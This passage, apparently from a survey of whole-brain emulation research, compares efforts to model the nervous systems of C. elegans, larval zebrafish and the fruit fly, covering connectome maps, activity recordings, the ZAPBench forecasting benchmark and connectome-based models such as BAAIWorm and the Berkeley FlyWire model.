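Randi and colleagues then looked for the cause in two ways. They first gave the model's connections whatever signs and strengths best matched the measurements, without adding any new connections. The fit improved but stayed poor.

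They next tested 18 mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides in the normal way. The wiring map matched these worms better than it matched normal ones, as expected if signals outside the wiring had caused some of the mismatch. The team also found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. One pair was the left and right AVD neurons, which have little or no wiring between them. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues had already identified AVD neurons as likely to send peptide signals to their own type.

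This work does not show that neuropeptides explain why the connectome fails, although short accounts of it usually say so. Agreement was still poor in the mutants. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the model's wrong assumptions about how fast neurons respond, or from noise or differences between worms. But part of the mismatch does not depend on any model. Many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse were unconnected by the team's test, and the neuron RID, which has few and weak outgoing wires, set off strong responses in several cells that it does not directly contact.

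The team also built a simulation directly from the recorded responses, without using the wiring. It predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the connectome model did.

The atlas is far from a full description of a worm. The light-sensitive strain crawls at no more than a fifth of the normal speed, so its neurons may not work exactly as a healthy worm's do. The team stimulated neurons only one at a time. Because the atlas is an average over many animals, it contains no individual's memories and no rule for how connections change.

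### How much of a living worm researchers can record

Recordings of normal activity are also incomplete. In worms held still, they cover about half of the 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues found no large dataset that covers 90% of the neurons in any worm.

Recording from a moving worm is harder. In 2023, one team filmed about 60 freely crawling worms for around 1,000 minutes in total, capturing about 150 head neurons at 1.7 frames a second. But a modeller also has to know which neuron is which to match the recordings to the wiring map. In the 42 worms for which identities are available, the team could name an average of 88 neurons, or 29% of the nervous system.

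The recordings also miss detail within each cell. To keep neighbouring neurons from blurring together, researchers usually put the calcium indicator only in the nucleus, but the signal is slower there and doesn't show activity confined to one branch of the neuron. Indicators that respond directly to voltage would be faster, which would be especially valuable in an animal with graded signals. But a team that used them in several hundred worms has so far recorded only individual neurons, for 30 to 60 seconds each. The small voltage changes in worm neurons are also hard to separate from noise.

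Simeon and colleagues estimated in 2024 how much more data it would take to predict a worm's neural activity by statistics alone. They pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to predict each moment of activity from the ones before. The networks don't represent the worm's biology, so even a much more accurate version would be a simulation and not an emulation. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds, or about 14 seconds. The team extrapolated from how the error fell as they added data, and estimated that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

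### BAAIWorm

The most detailed worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team in China published in December 2024. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it as a model of the entire 302-neuron system. But BAAIWorm's neural network has 136 neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues and *DD027*, a design document for OpenWorm's next models.

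The team built it in stages:

1. It modelled five neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel across the whole model, and checked them against patch-clamp recordings.
2. It gave the other 131 neurons the same values as whichever of the five had the most similar function.
3. It joined the neurons according to the connectome, then adjusted the strengths and delays of the connections until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings.
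4. It connected the network to a soft body with 96 muscles in a simulated fluid, and fed the concentration of food around the worm back into the sensory neurons.

The simulated worm zigzags towards food, as real worms do. In BAAIWorm, the worm's movement changes what it senses, a form of feedback that OpenWorm's 2018 version lacked. Padraig Gleeson of University College London, who has worked on OpenWorm, called BAAIWorm "an impressive body of work".

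It is harder to say how closely the model's mechanisms match the worm's. The team had direct electrical measurements for under 4% of the neurons in the model. It also did not require connections to be excitatory or inhibitory as their neurotransmitters would suggest, so the fitting process could make a connection excitatory where the real synapse is inhibitory, or the reverse. The model's correlations between pairs of neurons differ from the recorded ones with a mean squared error of 0.076, which means a typical error of about 0.28 (the square root) on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a fairly loose match, and because the team tuned the connections to reproduce recorded activity, the figure mostly measures how well the tuning worked.

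The team also found that removing the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from the model disrupted the network's activity and impaired forward movement. These tests show that the model needs its wiring to crawl. They would be stronger evidence about real worms if someone made the same change in an animal and got the same result.

BAAIWorm leaves out neuropeptides, as did every other worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed. Its connection strengths stay fixed after fitting, so it cannot learn and would fail the trained-worm test that Kaufman proposed. *DD027* concludes, encouragingly, that modellers can already build neurons at this level of detail without waiting for new experimental techniques. That is true of building them, but only more recordings can show whether the other 131 neurons resemble the five that the team checked.

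### Newer models and a way to test them

A group at the University of Washington has taken a more modular approach. Its software, modWorm, described in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025), lets researchers swap individual parts of a model and see what changes. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a thesis on the same software, describes a version with the complete connectome and seven biophysical modules, which cover steps such as turning neural activity into muscle force and muscle force into posture. The simulated worm moves forwards or backwards in response to the appropriate stimulus, and turns and shows avoidance when the stimuli come at the right times. The thesis also describes removing neurons from the model one after another to suggest which circuits might be responsible for responses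 such as the reaction to touch, and experimenters can check these predictions in living worms.

Another recent model covers much less of the worm but was tested with a more demanding comparison. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, models a core group of neurons that help to choose between forward and backward movement. The modellers stimulated each neuron in the model in turn, mapped the responses and compared the map with the same part of the Princeton atlas. Without any stimulus, the model settled into a state in which the forward neurons were more active than the reversal neurons, a bias that an earlier study had also found.

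Nobody could make this comparison before the atlas existed, and designers of a worm model could offer little evidence for it except that it crawled. They can now publish a score for how well the model predicts the effect of switching on each neuron.

### Plans to measure everything

Several groups now think the worm needs a single coordinated measurement programme. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) proposed to perturb every neuron systematically and work out how each turns its inputs into outputs. They argue that the techniques could scale to hundreds of thousands of experiments. Each named neuron occurs in every worm and does much the same job, so a team could spread the experiments over many animals and combine the results.

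That last assumption has limits. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, even though mostly the same cells touch each other. Averaging over many worms might therefore produce a circuit that no single worm has. The resulting error may be small, since all these worms behave similarly, but nobody has yet shown how much the differences matter.

Existing data on the worm's genes, wiring and activity come from different animals, which makes them hard to combine. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) propose taking every kind of measurement from the same worm. Researchers would first stimulate neurons in a living worm and film the responses. They would then preserve the worm and map its connections, and the molecules at each one, using expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope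 can show fine detail. Boyden and Körding hope that data from enough worms will show how a neuron's molecules determine its behaviour.

They would test the resulting model by checking its predictions. For example, they could remove an ion channel from the model and compare the result with a living worm in which they had edited out the gene for that channel.

Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Boyden's laboratory, made a similar case in 2026 in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* He said the failure to emulate the worm shows that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information, and proposed adding the chemical make-up of each connection and imaging of the whole animal as it behaves. The failure alone is weak evidence, because few people have tried to emulate the worm and most had little money, but the Princeton measurements support his conclusion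 much better.

OpenWorm also plans a single simulation of all 302 neurons with graded synapses. Its plan, *DD002*, describes the situation beforehand as "No whole-nervous-system simulation". To pass, the model must match measurements of real worms' crawling speed and the shape of their movements to within 15%, and the correlations between its neurons must be comparable to recorded ones.

These measurements are much more feasible than they were when Nemaload ended, but no one has yet funded the full set. Haspel and colleagues' plan would need thousands of hours of experiments, and as of September 2025 its backers had not published a budget. Nor had anyone set up a research organisation devoted to emulating the worm, although Kording had proposed one and Larson had called in 2021 for something like an "Allen Institute for *C. elegans*".

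### What a worm emulation would show

A successful worm emulation would show that researchers can measure the parts of a nervous system and use those measurements to reproduce the whole animal's behaviour on a computer. Researchers could then test which details the model needs by removing the neuropeptides, or replacing every neuron with a simpler one, and checking whether the model still predicts what real worms do. The results would help people working on larger animals decide what to measure.

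A failure could be as informative as a success if it came after a thorough attempt. If a team had data on the wiring, the molecules and the effects of perturbing every neuron, and its model still behaved wrongly, the current understanding of nervous systems would be missing something important. The failures so far don't support that conclusion, because none of those teams had all of that data.

We would learn much less from a successful worm emulation about whether the details that matter in a worm also matter in a mammal. One reason for doubt, besides the worm's graded signals, is that neuropeptides may work unusually well as fast signals in such a small animal because they don't have far to drift. Randi and colleagues note that the greater distances in larger brains could make these signals slower or weaker.

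A worm emulation would provide almost no evidence about whether the methods would scale to larger brains. A worm is about a twentieth of a millimetre thick, so researchers can see right through it with a microscope, and it has so few neurons that perturbation experiments are quick. At the Princeton team's pace of one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating each of the 188 neurons in the worm's head once takes about an hour and a half. Doing the same for every neuron in a fly's brain would take seven weeks, in a mouse's brain 67 years, and in a human brain about 82,000 years. Researchers could shorten this by stimulating many neurons at once or by sharing the work among many animals, but sharing requires finding the same neurons in every individual, as they can in the worm.

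## Larval zebrafish: recording and wiring from the same brain

Zebrafish are vertebrates, so their brains share a basic plan with ours. A week-old larva is also small and transparent enough for a microscope to film most of its neurons individually while it responds to what it sees. An electron microscope can then map the wiring of that same brain. Researchers have not done both for the whole brain of any other vertebrate.

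To find out whether a zebrafish neuron's connections explain its activity, a modeller needs an aligned dataset, meaning recordings and a wiring map from the same fish. In the worm, researchers can record neural activity in one animal, map the wiring of another and match the neurons by name, but only a few zebrafish neurons can be matched this way.

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Chen and colleagues (2026) cite this remark in *Connectivity and Dynamics across an Entire Vertebrate Brain*, which presents data close to what Crick described. The data cover the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which is only about a twelfth of a cubic millimetre.

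### One fish, filmed and then sliced

The data come from a joint project of Harvard University, the Janelia research campus and Google. Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), in *ZAPBench*, describe the recording and the early stages of the mapping, which went roughly as follows:

1. The team took a six-day-old larva whose neurons carried a calcium indicator, paralysed it and mounted it under a microscope. Electrodes on the tail picked up the signals that its nerves were sending to the muscles, so the team could tell when the fish was trying to swim.
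2. A projector showed patterns beneath the fish for two hours, under nine sets of conditions. In one, stripes drifted forwards and a computer moved them back whenever the fish tried to swim, as if it were making headway against a current. In another, its efforts had no effect for 15 minutes, which tends to make fish give up.
3. A sheet of laser light swept through the brain every 0.9 seconds while a camera photographed 72 layers. Software corrected for the brain's slow changes of shape and picked out 71,721 likely neurons.
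4. The team then sliced the brain and imaged it with an electron microscope, finely enough to show single synapses. Software traced the cells.
5. Software matched the cells in the film to the cells in the electron microscope images. A preliminary attempt found good matches for about 45,000. By 2026, according to Chen and colleagues, the matches covered a majority of the brain's neurons.
6. Proofreaders began correcting the tracing, and they are still at work.

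### How finished the wiring map is

In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome in about a year. A working draft now exists. According to the project's web page, Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, the draft is incomplete but includes about 140,000 neurons and their synapses, linked to the activity recordings. The team planned to release a "relatively complete" draft by the end of July 2026. Laboratories can request the current version if they agree not to submit any paper that uses it before 1 December 2027.

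Anyone who asked in 2025 whether the fish connectome would appear in 2026 would now have to decide whether a draft available on request counts. The publishing condition matters more from now on, because outside groups can already test models against the draft, but the public may not see most of their results until 2028.

Janelia expects proofreading to take about 35 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of recent larval zebrafish maps at about $100 per neuron, compared with an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome.

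The new neuron count also makes the recording look less complete. The 71,721 filmed cells are 72% of the usual round figure of 100,000 neurons, but only 51% of 140,000. Part of the gap exists because the map covers more tissue than the film, and some cells on the underside of the brain were too deep for the microscope. Both percentages are well below the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a whole brain.

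The first findings from the aligned data concern particular circuits. *Recurrent Networks across Inter- and Intra-Regions in the Whole Brain Vertebrate Connectome* (2026), a conference poster from Harvard, reports loops among the hindbrain neurons that command movement and long-range loops between two forebrain areas. The forebrain loops may be the fish's counterpart of the loops between thalamus and cortex in mammals.

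Harvard University has also released Fish1, a wiring dataset from a different larva, aged seven days. It contains 187,053 cell bodies, and outside researchers can help correct the tracing online. Nobody recorded this fish's activity, but chemical labels identify 26,915 of its cells as excitatory and 14,510 as inhibitory. The aligned fish mostly lacks such labels.

### ZAPBench: forecasting half a minute of brain activity

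Lueckmann and colleagues used the film to set up a public forecasting contest, the Zebrafish Activity Prediction Benchmark (ZAPBench). A model receives either 4 frames of recorded activity (about 4 seconds) or 256 frames (about 4 minutes) and has to predict how brightly every neuron will glow in each of the next 32 frames (about half a minute). The model may also use the neurons' positions and what the projector was showing.

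The score is the mean absolute error. For a prediction *h* frames ahead it is

MAE(h) = average of |predicted − recorded| over all neurons and all starting times,

where the brightness of each neuron is measured relative to its own baseline. Lower is better. The team used 70% of each condition for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for testing. It kept one condition, in which light and dark alternated on the fish's two sides, entirely out of training.

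Two simple rules serve as baselines. One predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in other showings of the same pattern.

Most models beat these rules overall, but by less than one might hope. When models were given 4 frames of history and predicted 32 frames ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat the lookup rule. With a short history, the best model was a neural network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video, and its lead was largest for the next frame. With a long history, four of the five models performed almost equally well.

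One of those four, Time-Mix, roughly tied for first place even though it predicts each neuron's activity only from that neuron's own past and so contains no connections between neurons. A good ZAPBench score is therefore not evidence that a model has captured the brain's wiring.

The error measure also has a weakness. Suppose a neuron is silent except for a one-frame burst in 20 frames. A model that always predicts silence has an average error of 0.05 of the burst's height. A model that predicts the burst one frame late is wrong in two frames, so its average error is 0.10, although it arguably describes the neuron better. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that the measure captures little about the pattern of activity and suggest adding others. They also note that brains are partly random, so even a perfect model would make some errors. Nobody knows how large those errors would be, so we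 can rank the models without knowing how much the best one could still improve.

Later models have scored better. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and repeatedly revise forecasting programs, keeping those that scored well. Given 4 frames of history, its best general program beat the video network at every distance except one frame ahead, and a second program written for that case scored best there. Both programs combined information across neurons. Each trained in under two hours on one modest graphics processor, while the video network needed 36 hours on 16 powerful ones.

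The same system also wrote a more biological version, which modelled the electrical behaviour of each neuron separately and then applied a learned correction for the influence of the others. It was about as accurate as the ordinary forecasting methods but did not beat the video network. So adding biological detail has not yet improved accuracy, although this version had no wiring map.

Scores from other projects are hard to compare with these. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an average error below 0.02 for the next step, but its model predicts the probability of a spike and uses recordings from other fish.

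### Does wiring improve prediction?

None of the ZAPBench models described above used the connectome. The best evidence so far on whether it would improve their predictions comes from a simulated fish, whose wiring is known exactly because people designed it.

Liu and colleagues published the simulation, simZFish, in 2025. It models the optomotor response, the reflex by which a fish swims along with moving scenery to hold its place in a current. The simulated fish has a jointed body 4 millimetres long, two cameras for eyes and simulated water to push against. Signals pass from the eyes through two stages of a visual area called the pretectum to command neurons, which set how hard the fish swims and which way it turns. When the scenery moves, the simulated fish produces a mix of swims and turns like that of real larvae. The model also predicted types of neural response that the team had not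 known about and later found in living fish. Those predictions are better evidence for the circuit than the swimming is. But the model covers only one reflex, and its designers assembled the circuit from earlier findings about many fish.

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski used simZFish as a test whose right answer they could look up. They recorded 36 units of the simulated brain for under seven minutes of simulated time, while the scenery moved in four ways. As in the ZAPBench work, a language model then wrote programs to predict the activity. They used the recordings from three kinds of motion to develop the programs and those from the fourth to test them.

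They first gave the true circuit the forecasting task without its visual input, and it did worse than the rule that predicts the recent average. The circuit's activity dies away when it has nothing to see, whereas in the recording the moving scenery kept it going. A contest that leaves out important inputs can therefore rank the correct model below a naive guess. ZAPBench does supply the visual patterns, but a real fish also smells, hears and feels things that nobody recorded. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski suggest using the connectome to find the sensory neurons and giving models their recorded activity as an input.

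They then compared two searches. In one, the language model could write any program. The best program was almost ten times as accurate as standard methods on familiar kinds of motion, but its accuracy fell sharply on the new kind. This program had replaced the connections from the first visual stage to the second with false connections inside the second stage.

In the other search, the language model received a description of the circuit's layout, including which connections existed but not their strengths or whether they excited or inhibited. The best program from this search performed much better on the new motion. It also recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections between the two visual stages. Its overall error in how strongly the units affected one another was more than 30 times smaller than the unconstrained program's.

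This is encouraging because a plain wiring map leaves out the strengths and signs of connections. If activity recordings can supply them, modellers may not need to measure every synapse. But the test was far easier than the real problem. The simulated recording had no noise, covered every unit in the part of the circuit under study and took a sample every millisecond. The real recording covers perhaps half the neurons and samples them about once a second.

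Researchers can use the draft connectome to run the scrambled-wiring comparison on the real fish, with the ZAPBench condition that the team kept out of training as the test. If the true wiring gives no advantage, either the recordings are too poor to show one or the missing details matter more than many modellers assume.

### Reading function from two real circuits

Studies of single circuits already suggest that wiring can reveal a lot. When a fish moves its eyes, its hindbrain sends the eye muscles a brief command and then has to hold the eyes at the new position. Neurons in a circuit called the oculomotor integrator do this by staying active after the command ends. The usual explanation is that they excite one another, which sustains activity that would otherwise fade.

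The Seung Lab, a connectomics group at Princeton University, hosts a partial connectome of the right side of the larval hindbrain that includes these neurons. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a network model from this wiring and used it to predict how neurons would represent eye position. The predictions agreed statistically with calcium recordings for the population as a whole, which is a weaker result than predicting each neuron in the fish that supplied the map.

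A simplified version of the integrator shows why getting the wiring nearly right may not be enough. Suppose activity in a single neuron fades with a time constant τ, and the circuit feeds back a fraction *w* of what is lost. The circuit's own time constant is then

T = τ / (1 − w).

If τ is 0.1 seconds, activity lasts about 10 seconds when *w* is 0.99 but only 2 seconds when *w* is 0.95. Underestimating the connection strength by 4% would therefore make the memory last a fifth as long as it should. Synapse counts are unlikely to give strengths that precisely, so a modeller would have to adjust at least the overall strength using recordings or behaviour.

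Boulanger-Weill, Kämpf and colleagues (2025) studied a circuit that accumulates evidence about which way the scenery is moving. They filmed its neurons in a larva and then traced the wiring of the same animal. They also labelled neurons of known function in other fish, and trained a program to tell a neuron's function from its shape. When they applied the program to a second brain, for which they had only a wiring dataset, the neurons it identified were connected in the same pattern. They then built a detailed model of the circuit and confirmed some of its predictions in experiments.

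This comes closest to what emulation needs, because it applied what was learned from a brain with recordings to a brain without them. It worked for a few types of neuron in one circuit. Sorting neurons into types is also much easier than predicting each neuron's activity from moment to moment.

### What the recording leaves out

The aligned fish was filmed at about one frame a second, roughly a hundred times slower than the fastest firing in zebrafish. As in most worm recordings, the indicator was in the nucleus, which also slows the signal. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore describe the data as a smoothed version of the brain's electrical activity. Two models that differ in the timing of every spike could fit the data equally well.

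Voltage imaging may fix this. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post announcing Zanichelli and colleagues' work, researchers can now detect single spikes in tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish. But nobody has yet used voltage imaging to record a whole brain, and a new recording would need a new wiring map from the same brain.

The fish could not move either. When it tried to swim, the computer shifted the scenery, but the fish felt no water flowing past and no bending of its tail. A model trained on this recording is unlikely to learn how such sensations change the brain's activity. The tasks were all visual, and damage from the light limited the session to two hours, which is too short to show much about how the fish learns over days.

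The brain was also still growing at six days old, and Lueckmann and colleagues occasionally saw new cells appear and others move during the recording. Errors in the first ZAPBench models tended to be larger in the pallium, a forebrain region that probably contributes to learning and memory. Researchers might therefore learn little from an accurate model of a larva about the abilities that people most want to preserve in a human emulation.

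Janelia is now expanding its work on *Danionella*, a tiny fish that stays transparent as an adult and has a richer social life than a zebrafish larva. NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026) reports that the number of scientists working on it there is likely to grow from about 10 to 100 or more. Gerry Rubin, Janelia's founding director, called the plan "a big, risky bet". If it succeeds, forecasters may stop watching the larval zebrafish before anyone has emulated its brain.

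### What a validated fish model would show

Suppose a model predicted the aligned fish's activity under new conditions, and predicted it better with the true wiring than with scrambled wiring. That would show that a connectome helps explain a vertebrate brain's activity. It would not show that the connectome alone is enough, because the modellers would also have used the same fish's recordings to set the connection strengths.

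To test whether a wiring map is enough to predict a brain's activity, researchers would need a second fish whose recordings are aligned with its wiring map. They could learn from the first fish how a neuron's shape, connections and chemistry relate to its behaviour, then model the second from its wiring map alone and compare the predictions with recordings they had kept aside. Success would support the detail-first strategy, which relies on carrying such rules over to the mouse. If the model failed until they fitted it to the second fish's recordings, the map would be missing something essential.

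The ZAPBench team expects models trained on its fish to predict neural activity less accurately in other fish, because wiring differs between individuals. It can't yet use a second wiring map to measure the drop in accuracy, because the cost of electron microscopy limited the project to one animal with both an activity recording and a wiring map.

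## The fruit fly: whole-brain models that predict responses

The larval zebrafish has good activity recordings but only a draft wiring map. The adult fruit fly has several wiring maps, but its living brain is hard to film, so modellers have concentrated on how much they can predict from the wiring. They can check their predictions unusually well because geneticists have bred flies in which light switches neurons of a single type on or off.

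### Three maps of the adult fly

FlyWire, the best-known map, came out in 2024 and covers the brain of one female fly. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) gives its size as 139,255 neurons and about 50 million chemical synapses. The map stops at the neck, so it lacks the nerve cord that drives the legs and wings.

Two newer maps include the nerve cord. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in Nature in June 2026, Bates, Phelps and colleagues mapped the brain and nerve cord of another female. They call the map embodied because they also worked out which muscles, organs and sense organs many of the neurons connect to. They then estimated how strongly a steady signal in one neuron would reach another, for about 24 billion pairs. Most groups of motor neurons were influenced most strongly by sensory neurons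 in the same part of the body. The brain regions for learning and navigation seemed to adjust these local loops without being essential to them.

Bates and colleagues warn that their influence scores cannot replace experiments. But if the scores are roughly right, a model of the brain alone lacks much of the machinery that produces a fly's behaviour.

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image them. The final paper came out in September 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the map the largest of any brain to date.

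| Map | Parts covered | Neurons | Proofreading, in person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, female | brain | 139,255 | 33 |
| Embodied connectome, female | brain and cord | about 156,000 | 39 |
| Male central nervous system | brain and cord | 166,691 | 44 |

The FlyWire proofreading figure comes from Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, and refers to the first version of the map.

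These maps include nearly every neuron, but they are much less complete for synapses. In the male map, proofreaders have traced the neurons on both sides of 40.1% of the detected connections. In the embodied connectome, 18% of synapses have an identified cell on both sides. The remaining synapses have at least one end on a fragment that nobody has yet attached to an identified cell, and models built from the maps generally leave them out.

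Fly brains are also very alike. Berg and colleagues sorted the male's neurons into 11,691 types and matched 97.5% of the neurons to a type in an earlier map. This similarity matters for testing models, because experimenters can't stimulate the fly that was mapped and have to look for the same type of neuron in living flies.

### A brain model with one adjustable number

The whole-brain model that a Berkeley group published in 2024 uses an early release of FlyWire with 127,400 neurons. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave all of them the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule:

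T × dv/dt = g − (v − V₀)

τ × dg/dt = −g

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and *g* is its input at that moment. Without input, the voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The input fades faster, with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When the voltage passes −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 millivolts and cannot spike again for 2.2 milliseconds.

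When neuron *j* spikes, every neuron *i* that it contacts receives extra input 1.8 milliseconds later:

gᵢ → gᵢ + sⱼ × nᵢⱼ × W

The number of synapses from *j* to *i*, nᵢⱼ, comes from the map. The sign sⱼ is +1 if neuron *j* is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. Software predicts which transmitter each synapse releases from the microscope images. The group treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half its synapses appeared to release GABA or glutamate, and treated all others as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin.

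W, the strength of a single synapse, is 0.275 millivolts throughout the brain. One spike arriving through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, because the input fades before the voltage has fully responded. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at nearly the same moment.

Shiu and colleagues tuned only W and took the other values from earlier measurements and models of fly neurons. They chose W so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at roughly 80% of its maximum rate.

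### From sugar to the feeding muscle

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. MN9 controls the muscle that lifts the largest segment. A run of the model goes like this:

1. The modeller makes the sugar-sensing neurons on the left side of the proboscis tip fire at random moments, at an average rate of between 10 and 200 spikes a second.
2. Each spike adds to the input of the neurons downstream. Those that reach the threshold fire and pass the signal on, and the others drift back to rest.
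3. At the lowest rate, 45 neurons in the brain become active. At the highest, 455 do, which is less than 0.4% of the total.
4. The signal reaches MN9 on both sides of the head, and the one on the right fires more. This fits the behaviour of real flies, which curve the proboscis towards the side where they taste food.

MN9's response is weak evidence on its own, because the group chose W to produce it. But W has the same value everywhere, so tuning it could not determine which neurons would carry the signal. To find those neurons, the group activated the model's 200 most responsive neurons one at a time, then silenced them one at a time while the sugar neurons fired. Forty-seven could each make MN9 fire when activated, and 14 of those 47 each cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth when silenced.

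Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond, and that eight would activate MN9.

### How often the predictions were right

The largest test was a screen of 106 cell types in the fly's main feeding region. Shiu and colleagues activated each type in the model at 50 spikes a second, then used light to activate the same type in ten living flies and watched the proboscis. The model predicted that activating 11 of the types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did.

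That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. However, most cell types don't move the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would have been right 92 times, or 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with only one false alarm.

Of the 164 predictions that the group could compare with experiments, 91% agreed with the results. Excluding the screen, where the right answer was usually "no", 84% agreed.

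Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. One class of taste neuron, called Ir94e after a receptor it carries, had seemed to attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9. The group then activated them in living flies and found that they suppressed feeding on weak sugar. The model also correctly predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would block the response to very strong sugar but Ir94e neurons would not.

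The model also made a correct prediction about the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate that neuron, and calcium imaging confirmed this. Based on the synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it. In the model, the group with 78 synapses also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, which cancels the group's effect. Nobody has yet checked this explanation in a fly.

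The results did not depend much on the exact value of W. Accuracy was 85% with W reduced by 30% and 88% with W raised by 30%, after the group adjusted the sensory input to compensate. The assumption about glutamate mattered more. When the model treats glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter taste no longer suppresses feeding, and the false alarm rate in the screen rises from 1% to 16%.

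### What the model leaves out

Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, whereas a living brain is always active. This makes inhibition hard to reproduce, since inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. The group thinks this explains why the model fails on a cell type called Phantom, whose activation makes real flies extend the proboscis. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that drives feeding. Activating Phantom in a fly may therefore free the third neuron from inhibition, but in the model the second neuron is already silent, so there is no inhibition to remove.

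The model also omits neuromodulation, which probably explains another of its failures. Real flies need a cell type called Usnea to feed, but the model predicted that silencing these cells would make no difference. Disabling a gene that Usnea cells need to process neuropeptides made flies behave as if the cells had been silenced, so Usnea probably works through chemicals that a wiring map does not show.

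The model's synapses never change strength, so it cannot learn. It has no internal states such as hunger or thirst, although hunger changes how real taste neurons respond. It also leaves out gap junctions, which the microscope images do not reveal, and treats neurons that signal with smooth voltage changes as if they spiked.

### A visual system trained to see motion

The last of those simplifications would be a serious problem in the fly's early visual system, where many neurons do not spike. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled this region with smoothly varying voltages. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They trained it to detect motion, as the real circuit does, and let the training set the unknown values rather than assuming a single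 strength for all synapses.

Without the wiring map, the model would have had well over a million values to set. The map, together with the assumption that neurons of the same type share the same properties, reduced this to 734. Each type has a resting voltage and a time constant, and each pair of connected types has a strength per synapse. To calculate the connection between two neurons, the model multiplies that strength by the number of synapses and by a sign based on which transmitters and receptors the cells make.

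Lappalainen and colleagues then trained the network on video clips, adjusting the 734 values until it could estimate how each part of the scene was moving. A small separate program read the estimate from the simulated neurons' activity. The program received activity from only one instant at a time, so the simulated neurons had to detect the motion.

The researchers trained 50 networks from different starting values without using recordings of neural activity, so all the published recordings could serve as tests. They compared the networks' predictions with results from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, experimenters already knew whether the cells respond more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The typical prediction across the networks was right for all 32, and the network that performed best on the motion task was right for 30. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect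 the motion of bright edges and T5 cells detect the motion of dark ones.

The team repeated the work with parts of the method removed to see what each contributed. Networks with the real wiring but random values instead of trained ones still predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light well, but they predicted the direction of motion badly. Networks trained with only a coarse map of which cell types connect to which made poor predictions overall. Wiring and connection signs were therefore enough to predict the light preference, while predicting direction required both detailed wiring and training.

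The 50 trained networks differed in how one subtype of T4 responded to motion. In real flies, this subtype responds to upward motion. It preferred upward motion in one group of networks, downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group's error was less than half a percent lower than that of the group with the direction backwards, so choosing between them on that basis would have been risky without the earlier experiments. *FlyHack* later found a similar problem with circuit explanations drawn from this model.

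The model covers the center of one eye's visual field and one of the many functions of fly vision. The team assembled a wiring template from partial maps and repeated it across 721 columns, so the model does not represent any particular fly.

### The same settings on another fly's map

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) gave the Berkeley model a harder test. They applied its equations and all its values, including W, unchanged to the embodied connectome. They then tested 15 pathways whose role in the fly is known, and wrote down what would count as a pass before each test. They repeated every test on a network with scrambled connections, in which each neuron kept its number of connections and its sign.

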